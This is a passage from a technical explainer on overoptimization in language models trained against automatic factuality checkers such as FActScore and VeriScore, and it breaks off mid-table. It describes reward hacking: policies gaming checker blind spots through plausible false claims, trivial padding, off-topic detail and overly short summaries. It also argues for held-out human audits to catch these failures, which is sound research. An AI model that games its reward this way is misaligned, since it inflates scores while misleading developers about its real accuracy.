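# Held-out human audits for detecting overoptimization against automatic factuality checkers

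## Automatic factuality checkers as training rewards, and how a score can rise without accuracy

An automatic factuality checker is a program that estimates how much of a text is true. It splits the text into short statements, looks up evidence for each, and has a language model judge whether the evidence supports it. Researchers first built such checkers to compare finished language models, since checking long answers by hand is slow and expensive. Developers now also use them during training. The model writes answers, the checker grades them, and the training algorithm makes highly graded answers more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and a copy of it saved during training is called a *checkpoint*.

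A checker that grades finished models well can still be a poor training reward. Every checker credits some false statements, and a policy trained against it for long enough can learn to make more of them. *Overoptimization* occurs when the score rises while the share of true statements stalls or drops. The most direct way to detect it is a *human audit*, in which people fact-check a sample of the policy's answers and their labels are not used for training.

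### From an answer to a score

In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern that later checkers follow. They asked three commercial systems (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI) for biographies of 183 people. Their automatic checker, FActScore, works in four steps.

1. A language model breaks each sentence into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. A sentence about the singer Ylona Garcia's television work yields "She has appeared in ASAP" as one fact and "She has appeared in Maalaala Mo Kaya" as another. Human annotators found support for her appearance in ASAP and none for the other.
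2. A retriever pulls five passages from the person's Wikipedia page.
3. A judge, again a language model, receives the passages and the fact, followed by the question "True or False?"
4. The program takes the share of facts marked true in each answer and averages over all the answers in which the model did not refuse.

The unit matters because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of its sentences contained both kinds. From here on, a *claim* is a single checkable statement like these, and the *checker score* is the share of claims that the checker credits as correct.

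Biographies suit this method unusually well, since nearly every sentence in one is checkable. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapts it to other kinds of writing. VeriScore extracts only *verifiable* claims, which describe a single event or state with the times, places and qualifiers needed to identify it. It drops advice, opinion and fiction. It then uses each claim as a Google Search query, and the judge checks the claim against the titles and snippets of up to ten results. In principle a claim can be supported, contradicted or inconclusive, but the released version merges the last two into one "unsupported" label. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which aims to speed up the procedure, starts from VeriScore because that metric covers more domains than earlier ones.

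VeriScore also changes the arithmetic at the end. If an answer contains C claims, of which S have support, then

precision P = S / C

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or zero when S is zero.

In VeriScore, K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that models produce in a domain, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday chat prompts. If K is 20, an answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.67, while an answer with thirty claims, twenty of them supported, scores 0.80 even though a third of its claims are unsupported. That trade between accuracy and coverage is defensible in an evaluation, but using the score as a reward encourages a model to write more. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its primary measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

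### From a score to a reward

Developers have two main ways to turn such a score into training.

Preference tuning needs pairs of answers to the same question, one marked better. With a checker in hand nobody has to ask a human which is better. The developer samples several answers from the policy, scores them, and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains on the pairs without any separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write its loss for one pair as

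−log σ( λ·log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − λ·log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

The λ used here corresponds to β in the source's notation. π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, π_ref is the same probability under the frozen starting model, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the policy shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

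In online reinforcement learning, the reward function scores new answers from the policy throughout training. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy generates a group of answers, say eight, to each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with above-mean rewards more likely and those with below-mean rewards less likely.

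Training against a checker takes many checker calls. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to score 400 GPT-4o answers with the prompted version of their checker, about $2.60 an answer at 2024 prices. At that rate, scoring eight answers to each of a thousand questions would have cost over $20,000. Cheaper checkers are therefore attractive for training, and they are usually smaller models that imitate a larger one. Song and colleagues made one by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on verdicts from GPT-4o.

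Both methods depend only on how answers to the same question compare, which offers some protection against checker errors. A checker that is wrong at the same rate on every answer still tends to rank the more accurate answer higher. This protection weakens when the error rate depends on how an answer is written, because the policy controls the writing.

### The score identity and the gap

A little algebra makes this precise. Let p be the *true accuracy*, the share of claims that are in fact correct. Let a be the true-credit rate, the share of true claims that the checker credits, and let b be the *false-credit rate*, the share of false claims that it credits. Every credited claim is either true or false, so

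checker score = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

Suppose p = 0.60, a = 0.90 and b = 0.20. True claims contribute 0.54 to the score and false ones 0.08, for a total of 0.62. If training raises b to 0.50 while p and a stay the same, false claims contribute 0.20 and the score rises to 0.74, although the policy is exactly as accurate as before. If accuracy, p, also drops to 0.50, the score is 0.70, which is still higher than where it started.

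The *gap* is the checker score minus true accuracy. It starts at 0.02 in the example and grows to 0.14. Written out,

gap = (1 − p)·b − p·(1 − a),

which is the false claims that got credit minus the true claims that did not. The two kinds of error cancel, and a gap near zero can therefore hide a poor checker. In the example, the opening gap of two points is what remains after eight points of undeserved credit and six points of withheld credit.

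The gap between score and accuracy can also change when the checker's error rates do not. If a and b stay at 0.90 and 0.20 while accuracy improves from 0.60 to 0.70, the score rises to 0.69 and the gap falls from 0.02 to −0.01. If auditors instead found that the gap was still 0.02, the score would be 0.72, and with a unchanged, b would have risen from 0.20 to 0.30. A constant gap while the score rises is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the checker's error rates have stayed the same.

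It is tempting to measure a and b once, before training, and correct the score from then on. Solving the identity gives p = (score − b)/(a − b). Put in the final score of 0.74 with the old rates and the formula returns an accuracy of 0.77, when the truth is 0.60. The correction only works with error rates measured on the current checkpoint, which means new human labels. (The identity is exact when all claims go into one pool. FActScore averages answer by answer, so claims in short answers weigh more, and the three rates must use the same weights.)

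Min and colleagues had human labels for all three systems, so their data show directly how much a checker's errors depend on which system wrote the text. The table gives scores in percent, with the difference from the human score in brackets.

| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Retrieval, ChatGPT as judge | 47.6 (+5.1) | 65.1 (+6.8) | 72.3 (+0.8) |
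| Retrieval, Inst-LLaMA as judge | 56.6 (+14.1) | 75.4 (+17.1) | 71.6 (+0.1) |
| Retrieval, Inst-LLaMA plus a second test | 41.1 (−1.4) | 58.7 (+0.4) | 61.6 (−9.9) |

Inst-LLaMA is a small open model, and the second test scores how well each word of the fact fits the source text. A fact must pass both to earn credit. The same Inst-LLaMA judge is almost perfect on PerplexityAI but seventeen points too generous on ChatGPT. If the error rates a and b were fixed, the identity implies that the gap would shrink as accuracy rose. For both single-judge rows, the gap widens between InstructGPT and ChatGPT, so, sampling noise aside, the error rates changed with the model that wrote the text. Min and colleagues report an error below 2%, but they reach it by using the best checker for each system, a choice that requires human labels. A policy in training is in effect a series of new models, and each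 new one has no human labels yet for choosing its checker.

### Three failures, and which of them auditors will catch

The textbook case is a rise in the share of false claims that the checker accepts. Min and colleagues found that most of the ChatGPT judge's errors were unsupported facts that it marked as supported. When they sorted thirty of its errors by cause, 70% came from retrieved passages with no direct evidence either way and another 17% from distracting passages. That suggests the judge falls back on plausibility when the passages don't settle the claim. A different judge accepted "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect, an error Min and colleagues attribute to a bias from names to nationalities. A policy can exploit such errors without planning to, because training reinforces whatever scored well, and plausible false claims score well.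 Human auditors who look the claims up will find the false ones, so the gap between the checker's score and the audited accuracy widens.

Facts late in a biography are less accurate than early ones, and facts about obscure people are far less accurate than facts about famous ones. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for famous people to 16% for obscure ones. A policy can therefore raise its score by giving only a person's nationality and profession, which makes its answers more accurate but less useful. FActScore does not penalize this because it measures precision alone and skips refusals. A human accuracy audit does not detect the problem either, because accuracy really did rise and the gap between the automatic and human scores does not widen.

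VeriScore's recall term discourages a policy from raising its score by making fewer claims, but it can reward padding. On a set of short factual questions, 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims were supported, against 72.7% of Claude 3 Haiku's. Haiku still got the higher VeriScore because it made 5.5 claims per answer to GPT-4o's 3.4, and K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, was 4. A policy trained on that reward can add claims that are true but trivial. Song and colleagues found that an earlier checker, SAFE, extracted "3.2 is a number" and "Longwood House is a place" as claims. Padding can also be off-topic. Annotators marked 14.8% of PerplexityAI's facts as irrelevant, and the published human scores can be reproduced only by counting those facts as failures. The automatic judge has no label for irrelevance and must answer True or False. To detect these problems, auditors need to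 record more than whether each claim is true. Min and colleagues recommend reporting refusals and the number of facts alongside the score, and auditors would also need a separate label for relevance.

When a checker's source lacks a fact, the checker can reject a true claim, so fewer true claims earn credit. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for thirty facts about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir listed in Google Books. Missing evidence is a larger problem for VeriScore. When annotators compared 320 claims with search results, the results contradicted nine and were inconclusive for 135. VeriScore merges these two categories, so a claim that the search snippets don't mention scores zero, just like one they refute. Song and colleagues observed that supported claims tend to resemble encyclopedia text. Training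 on this reward could therefore push a policy to write more like an encyclopedia and leave out true claims that take reasoning to confirm.

A source can also be wrong. According to the text of one Wikipedia article, a film director won several awards for a debut, but the article's own table listed only one. A checker that relies on the text will mark the false claim as correct.

Auditors can catch bad evidence only if they may consult other sources, and the human studies behind both checkers did not allow that. Min and colleagues' annotators labelled facts against English Wikipedia, and Song and colleagues' annotators judged each claim from the search results the program retrieved. These studies can show whether the judge's verdicts follow from its evidence but not whether the evidence is right, and an audit with the same design would have the same limitation.

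The identity covers only claims that the extractor lists. VeriScore discards opinions and hypotheticals by design, so a policy could phrase a false statement so that the extractor skips it. The error would then affect neither the score nor an audit of the extracted claims. Auditors would have to start from the full answer to find it.

### The measured shape of overoptimization

The clearest measurements come from models trained on human preferences, where the reward comes from a *reward model*, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained policies to summarize Reddit posts this way. To see how far they could optimize against one early reward model, they trained a series of policies with progressively weaker constraints and asked human labelers to compare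 each policy's summaries with reference summaries written by the posters. The summaries improved with light optimization, but as optimization increased, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with human judgment, so the summaries it scored higher tended to be worse.

Optimization against ROUGE, an older metric that counts word overlap with a reference, followed a similar pattern, but quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level. ROUGE also agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the models trained with human feedback. Those models had not been trained on ROUGE, so a metric can become less reliable simply because the texts it scores have changed.

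The restraint in these experiments is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting model:

KL = the average, over answers y that the trained policy writes, of log[ π(y) / π_init(y) ].

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting model is zero when the two are identical. At a KL of 3, the trained policy's answers are typically about twenty times as probable under it as under the starting model (e³ ≈ 20). A simpler way to optimize is best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its KL can be calculated without sampling as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand answers.

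Human labels were too expensive for anyone to trace the whole curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by replacing the humans. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, declared its scores to be the truth, and called it the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. On 90% of these they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized policies against each proxy and read off the gold score along the way. With d = √KL, the gold score R followed two curves:

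best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it erodes. Both are fitted constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance, or four times the peak KL. The reinforcement learning gain declines more gently and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the peak KL. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on n up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it at n = 60,000.

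"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also reports several results relevant to factuality training. Larger proxies trained on more data led to less overoptimization, while a larger policy did not overoptimize noticeably more. An explicit KL penalty gave no benefit over stopping earlier, though this may depend on the experiment's settings. KL was also a poor measure for comparing methods, since reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain. A team can therefore learn little about where its own run will peak from a KL limit used in another training recipe.

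They also considered what kind of error could make the gold score fall. If the proxy were the truth plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting on it would raise the gold score less than the proxy score, but the gold score would still keep rising. Since it fell, either the noise was less well behaved or the proxy had a systematic error that optimization could exploit. A checker that credits plausible false claims has a systematic error.

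DPO is also prone to overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of KL constraint and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. Quality rose and then fell as KL grew, and Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well. Under weak constraints, the models were often at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data. For DPO, how accurately the trained model ranked preferred answers above rejected ones had little or no relation to the quality of what it wrote, so the ordinary training statistics give developers no warning of a decline.

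A gold model is a convenient stand-in for human judgment, but its errors count as correct by definition. If gold and proxy share a weakness, such as overrating confident prose, then a policy that exploits it appears to improve on both, and the experiment records progress where a person would see none. Shared weaknesses are likely here because both were GPT-3 models and the proxies were trained on gold labels. The gold labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike human labels. None of these experiments, including Stiennon and colleagues', measured the truth of individual claims along the curve. They establish that the hump exists for learned rewards, but not at what KL a policy trained on FActScore or VeriScore would reach it.

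In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the quantity that the earlier formulas lacked, the amount of data behind the proxy. In their law the achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and K is the KL budget. Past the point where K equals roughly log M, further optimization buys nothing and risks harm. The safe budget is thus a property of the reward's training data, and a stingy one: ten times the comparisons add only 2.3 to it. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the ceiling by a factor of about 1.4 if one takes the bare formula at face value.

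The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. With noise-free labels, the square-root-of-log form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fit nearly as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments again involved no humans, and they reweighted or selected from a fixed pool of sampled answers instead of training a policy.

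I expect a retrieval-based checker to follow the law only loosely. It retrieves new evidence for every claim, which a preference model cannot do, and this should raise the highest accuracy that training can reach. But the judge that reads the evidence is still a model trained on finite data, and nobody has published the corresponding curve for a retrieval-based checker.

### What "held out" requires

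An audit can only detect overoptimization if training has had no chance to adapt to it. Four things have to stay out of reach.

An audit is held out only if its human verdicts are kept out of the reward and are not used to fine-tune the judge or adjust its prompt. A team that audits ten checkpoints and ships the one with the best result has still weakly optimized against the audit, so that result will somewhat overstate the checkpoint's accuracy. Auditing the chosen checkpoint again on a fresh sample corrects this.

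The questions should also be new, and preferably about new subjects. Aouad and colleagues tested on 128 prompts that were not used in the proxy's training. When Min and colleagues moved from their labelled biographies to a larger comparison of models, they chose 500 people who were not in the first set. Rewording questions about the same people would be a weaker test, because a policy may have learned which claims about them score well.

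Auditors who work from the same evidence as the checker, such as a Wikipedia snapshot or ten snippets, will repeat the mistakes it makes when that evidence is incomplete or wrong. They need permission and time to search elsewhere.

Where human audits are too expensive to run at every checkpoint, a team can use a *held-out verifier*, an automatic judge that grades the policy but never supplies its reward. Replacing the model inside VeriScore with a stronger one is not enough to create such a verifier, because the search step is unchanged and still misses the same evidence. A verifier is also less independent if the reward judge was trained on its verdicts. VeriScore's open-weight judge was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, so if a team trains a policy against that judge, GPT-4o's approval is weaker evidence that the policy has become more accurate.

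## FactTune and entailment-trained summarizers: human checks after training

One way to look for a growing gap between checker scores and actual accuracy is to train a model against a checker, then have people fact-check what it writes. Two research groups published such checks in 2023. One trained a language model to write more accurate biographies and medical answers, and the other trained summarizers to keep to the source article. People rated both groups' trained models as considerably more accurate. Judging by the numbers, training also seems to have mostly removed errors the checker could already detect.

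### FactTune

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) estimate that human fact-checking of 505 biographies costs about $2,000, and they try to train a more accurate model without it. Their method, FactTune, samples several answers to each prompt from the open model Llama-1-7B, ranks them by FActScore and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. To compute FActScore, GPT-3.5 extracts the claims from each answer, and a small Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking judges them.

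The preprint covers 355 well-known people and 200 common medical conditions. Ten biographies of one person give 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set give about 13,300 pairs before ties are removed. The medical set is about the same size. Before DPO, the model learned to imitate all the sampled answers, good and bad, and this supervised model is the baseline for every comparison below.

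According to the automatic checker, FactTune reduced errors without losing correct facts. On the preprint's test biographies, correct facts per answer rose from 13.8 to 14.8, while incorrect ones fell from 12.2 to 3.8. A variant that ranked answers by the model's own confidence, without using Wikipedia, reached nearly the same score but lost about three correct facts per biography.

All of this relies on the same checker that chose the training pairs, so Tian and colleagues added a human check. They hired workers through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants, at an estimated $16 to $18 an hour. Each worker received a prompt, the model's answer and the title of the Wikipedia article to check it against. The worker counted the facts in the answer and then the incorrect ones. The preprint's validation table, in percent, with the gains worked out:

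| Dataset | Judge | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Human workers | 58.2 | 84.6 | +26.4 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9 | 92.1 | +25.2 |
| Medical questions | Human workers | 66.2 | 83.8 | +17.6 |
| Medical questions | FActScore | 53.4 | 80.6 | +27.2 |

The later conference version, *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024), has larger datasets, with 463 people and 295 conditions, and new main results. It reports exactly the same figures for the human check as the preprint, so the group evidently did not redo it. The preprint gave no sample size for this check, but the conference version reports "a subset of 25 generations per model", which could mean 25 for each dataset or 25 in total.

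The audited answers do not look typical of the full test sets. The medical gain in FActScore is 27.2 points on the audited answers, but 7.7 on the preprint's full test set and 14.6 on the conference version's. For the full-set figures, medical facts also had to be relevant, which may explain part of the difference. Biographies had no relevance test, yet the tuned model scores 92.1 on the audited biographies and 81.2 on both full test sets. Neither version explains how Tian and colleagues chose the answers to audit.

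### Reading the gains against each other

Tian and colleagues conclude that their models "do not suffer from extreme reward overoptimization". Human-rated accuracy rose by 26 and 18 points, which supports this conclusion.

The FactTune paper does not compare the gains in human scores with the gains in checker scores. On biographies the two gains nearly matched, and the gap (checker score minus human score) went from 8.7 points to 7.5. On medical questions the checker score rose almost ten points more than the human score, and the gap went from −12.8 to −3.2. The score identity complicates the obvious reading, that the biography result is reassuring and the medical result suspicious.

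In the biographies, about 42 of every 100 claims were false before training and about 15 were false after. If the checker credited every true claim, it caught 33 of the false claims and credited 9 before training, and caught 8 and credited 7 or 8 afterward. On that assumption, FactTune removed three quarters of the errors that the checker could detect and very few of the rest, so the false-credit rate rose from 21% to 49%. If the checker credited only 95% of true claims, the number of credited false claims would be near 12 per 100 both before and after training.

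This pattern can arise even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit the checker, because training removes the errors the checker detects and the others make up a growing share of what is left. On these figures, a second round against the same checker could remove only about eight more errors per 100 claims, and it would reward a similar number. One error that remains after tuning appears in the preprint's sample biography of Greta Gerwig, which credits her with an Oscar nomination for Best Actress for *Lady Bird*, when her nominations for that film were for directing and writing.

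On the medical questions, the checker was stricter than the workers. Before training, it must have rejected at least 19% of the facts they accepted, and after training, at least 4%. The policy may have learned to phrase true claims the way Wikipedia does, which would narrow the gap without any loss of accuracy. The checker may also have begun to credit more false claims, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it credited 80% of true claims both before and after training, the share of false claims it credited would have had to rise from 1% to 84%. Both changes probably contributed, but their proportions can't be determined from the published totals. To measure them, auditors would have to label the same individual claims that the checker judged.

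The workers did not split the text into single claims as GPT-3.5 does, which weakens every comparison above. GPT-3.5 splits "born in 1951 in Paris" into two claims, while a worker may count it as one fact. Ten claims with two errors give an accuracy of 80%, but a worker who groups them into five facts, two of them wrong, gets 60%. This effect may differ before and after training. Tian and colleagues noticed that the tuned models write simpler, more direct sentences, and GPT-4 rated the tuned Llama-1 as less conversational on 31 of 40 questions. Simpler sentences leave less to group together, so the accuracy gain measured by the workers may be somewhat too large, which would hide a widening gap between the human and automatic scores on the biographies.

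The workers also used Wikipedia, the same source as the checker, so their counts cannot show whether a policy benefits from Wikipedia's errors or omissions. Neither version gives confidence intervals, the number of workers per answer or how often they agreed. Twenty-five answers are probably too few to confirm a ten-point difference.

As a further check, Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 count the factual errors in answers from the supervised model, FactTune and the confidence-based variant. GPT-4 had no part in the reward, so it is a held-out verifier. Its average error counts correlated strongly with FActScore's, but the correlation was computed from only six averages, from three models on two datasets. It would be just as strong if GPT-4 had found half the improvement that FActScore found. Error counts also fall when answers contain fewer facts, and the tuned biographies in the preprint averaged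 18.6 facts, down from 25.9.

The human check also covers only well-known people. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) used the same idea of ranking a model's own answers by FActScore, and tested Llama-2 7B on the 183 names from Min and colleagues' original study, some of them obscure. The score rose from 37.9 to 41.6, a much smaller gain than FactTune's. The experiments differ in other ways, so this is not a failed replication, but a human check on famous people is a poor guide to how the method works on obscure ones.

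Lin and colleagues also measured a drawback of factuality tuning that counting true and false facts does not capture. When they compared a 70-billion-parameter model tuned only on factual preferences with one tuned to follow instructions, an automatic judge rated the fact-tuned model's answers better only 40.8% of the time. In the conference version of the FactTune paper, Tian and colleagues similarly report that GPT-4 rated the tuned model more fluent than the supervised one on only 33% of samples.

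### Summarizers trained on entailment

A summarizer needs no encyclopedia, because the article it summarizes is the evidence. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an entailment classifier as the reward. Such a classifier takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first. Theirs, with 11 billion parameters, gives one verdict on the whole summary and does not split it into claims. For a summary y of an article,

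reward = (1 − α)·log Pr(entailed) − α·log[ π(y) / π_start(y) ]

where π_start is the summarizer before reinforcement learning and α sets how strongly the second term holds the policy near it. Roit and colleagues compared a lightly constrained policy, with α = 0.1, and a more constrained one, with α = 0.2 and less random sampling.

Their main dataset, XSum, consists of BBC news articles, with each article's opening sentence removed and used as the reference summary. Opening sentences often contain details that appear nowhere else in the article, so a model trained on them learns to add unsupported details. Human raters found only 23.6% of these reference summaries fully supported by the articles.

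The human evaluation covered 100 test articles, with three raters for each summary. The eleven raters were native English speakers who had passed a short training round. They answered yes or no to four questions: whether the summary was comprehensible, whether the article supported all of it, whether it captured the main idea, and whether it was concise. They had to answer "no" for even a slight deviation, and if a summary was unsupported, they had to give the unsupported phrase. All three raters agreed about support on 60% of the examples.

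Roit and colleagues also computed a second automatic metric, Q², which generates questions about a summary and compares the answers found in the summary with those found in the article. Because Q² was not used as a reward, it too is a held-out verifier. The table gives the largest summarizer's scores in percent. The "filtered" model was trained without reinforcement learning, using only the 60% of reference summaries that the classifier accepted.

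| Summarizer | Classifier | Q² | Raters: supported | Raters: main idea | Raters: concise | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.9 | 41.1 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 21.7 |
| Filtered | 74.5 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 20.7 |
| α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 48.4 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 20.1 |
| α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 54.8 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 17.7 |

The classifier, Q² and the raters all ranked the four models in the same order. The lightly constrained policy gained 31 points with the classifier and 29 with the raters. Lowering α from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the raters' score by 18 points and the classifier's by 12, so harder optimization was still improving factuality as judged by the raters within this range. Filtering, however, raised the classifier's score by more than ten points but the raters' by only four and Q² by two.

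The published confidence interval for the best policy's support rating is 56.6 ± 5.6. That width would be correct if the 300 ratings were independent, but they are not, because three people rated each summary. If the three always agreed, the interval would be ± 9.7. The rise from 27.3 is clear with either interval, but the difference between the starting model and the α = 0.2 policy is less certain.

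The same arithmetic as for the biographies gives a more extreme result here. It assumes that the 100 articles are typical of the full test set that the classifier scored, and that the classifier accepted every supported summary. Before training, about 73 of every 100 summaries contained something unsupported, and the classifier flagged 36 of these and missed 37. After training with α = 0.1, 43 were unsupported, of which it flagged 5 and missed 38. Nearly all the improvement came from errors that the classifier could detect, and the false-credit rate rose from about 50% to 88%. Part of this reflects different standards, since the raters rejected summaries for slight deviations, while the classifier accepted any summary it scored as more likely than not to be entailed.

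Roit and colleagues looked at what the classifier had missed. By majority vote, 39 of the best policy's 100 summaries were unsupported, and 28 of those had small additions such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish Ambassador, which Roit and colleagues accept as true, but the article mentioned him without saying what he did. The classifier had accepted most of these summaries, perhaps because it drew on what it had learned in training as well as on the article. They acknowledge that a policy cannot learn to avoid errors that its reward does not detect.

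The O'Malley case also shows that a statement can be true without being supported by the article. An auditor checking facts against the whole web would have passed that detail. The 43 in 100 summaries rated unsupported therefore can't all be counted as false, and these support ratings are not directly comparable with FactTune's accuracy figures.

As a side effect of training, the best policy's summaries were 18% shorter than the starting model's and copied more from the article. The share of their words that also appear in the article rose from 69% to 75%, and a measure of the length of copied stretches rose from 0.79 to 0.98. That is still below the 1.21 and 1.42 of two earlier systems built for faithful summaries. Since ratings for main idea and conciseness also improved, the shorter summaries seem to have lost mostly minor details.

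A much smaller summarizer, with 220 million parameters, did worse under the α = 0.2 settings. Its entailment rate rose well above its starting point, but its summaries shrank to half the length of the references. Roit and colleagues call this "hacking" the reward. Raters who checked only whether the source supported each summary might well have approved such short ones. The problem was visible in the summary lengths recorded during training, and asking raters about the main idea also helps guard against it.

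Copying can be a larger problem in long answers written from retrieved passages. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for its share of supported sentences leads to shortcuts such as copying. It therefore measures errors only among the sentences that the model wrote itself, using a judge that is never used in training and comes from a different model family than the reward's checker.

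### One audit at the end of training

Both groups had people check only the finished models, though Roit and colleagues also examined intermediate checkpoints. They took 200 articles, compared the summaries at intervals of 4,000 training steps, and selected 60 cases in which the classifier's label had changed. Most had changed once, from rejected to accepted. In 27 of the 60 cases the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a specific statement with a vaguer one.

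For the summaries in this history, however, Roit and colleagues report the classifier's verdicts but no human ones. In one early summary, a Nigerian official said that the militant group Boko Haram was no longer a threat, after a mosque attack that killed at least 82 people. In the next version, the official denied that the group was behind an attack that killed more than 100. The classifier rejected the early version and accepted the later one.

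Without human labels from the middle of training, nobody can tell whether an earlier checkpoint was better. On the reinforcement-learning curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, a policy trained to three times the KL of the peak still keeps 78% of the best gain. A final audit that compares this policy with the starting model will find a large improvement and no sign of overoptimization.

Nobody knows whether FactTune follows such a curve. If it did, and training had stopped at three times the KL at the peak, the 26-point human gain on biographies would be down from 34 points at an earlier checkpoint. This is plausible, since Rafailov and colleagues found early peaks in DPO training.

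An audit done only at the end of training also can't show when human-judged accuracy and the checker score diverged. For the medical questions, the published final figures are 84% for the humans and 81% for the checker, and two different histories could have produced them. If both figures had already reached those levels halfway through training, the gap would have changed early, perhaps as the policy picked up Wikipedia's phrasing, and the second half of training would have been wasted but harmless. If the halfway figures were instead 88% for the humans and 72% for the checker, the second half would have raised the score by nine points and lowered accuracy by four, which is overoptimization.

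## Online training against VeriScore and retrieval-based checkers, without human checks

In FactTune, the checker ranked a fixed set of answers before DPO training began. In online reinforcement learning, a policy that happens to produce a kind of answer the checker overrates can go on to produce more answers of that kind.

Four projects from 2025 and 2026 trained policies online to write more factual long answers, using either VeriScore or a reward that takes less compute. Nearly all the evidence that these policies became more accurate comes from other automatic judges. These judges detected policies that padded answers with irrelevant truths or cut them too short, but they were unlikely to detect one whose false claims had become harder to spot.

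### A reward with three parts

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions. The paper first appeared in August 2025, but the figures here are from the July 2026 revision. VeriScore normally took about two minutes per answer, too slow for online training. The team cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, with Llama-3.3-70B extracting and judging the claims.

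Training had two stages. The model first wrote ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions and learned to imitate the one with the highest precision. It then trained with GRPO on about 4,000 other questions, with four answers to each. The reward for an answer was

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that VeriScore supports. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

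The precision term, F/(T + 1), adds one to the denominator to avoid division by zero. This slightly favors longer answers, since an answer with one claim, if supported, scores 0.5, while one with fifty supported claims scores 0.98. The detail term, λ·log(1 + F), rewards additional supported claims at a diminishing rate. At λ = 0.01, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.007 to the reward, the same as a gain of 0.7 percentage points in precision. The relevance term has a much larger effect. At μ = 0.1, beating the starting model's answer adds as much as a gain of ten percentage points in precision. The starting model itself judges relevance by writing its own answer and picking the better of the two.

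An answer from the early experiments shows why a relevance term was needed. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and instead gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but told the reader almost nothing about Wildes.

### What the helpfulness judge caught

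Chen and colleagues tested each policy on six sets of questions, including biographies, everyday chat requests and a set chosen for its difficulty. They measured factuality with VeriScore. For helpfulness, GPT-4o compared each answer with the starting model's answer to the same question, so a win rate of 50% means the two models are equally good. GPT-4o never supplied the reward, so it is a held-out judge of helpfulness. The table gives averages over the six sets.

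| Reward used in training | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision + detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision + relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
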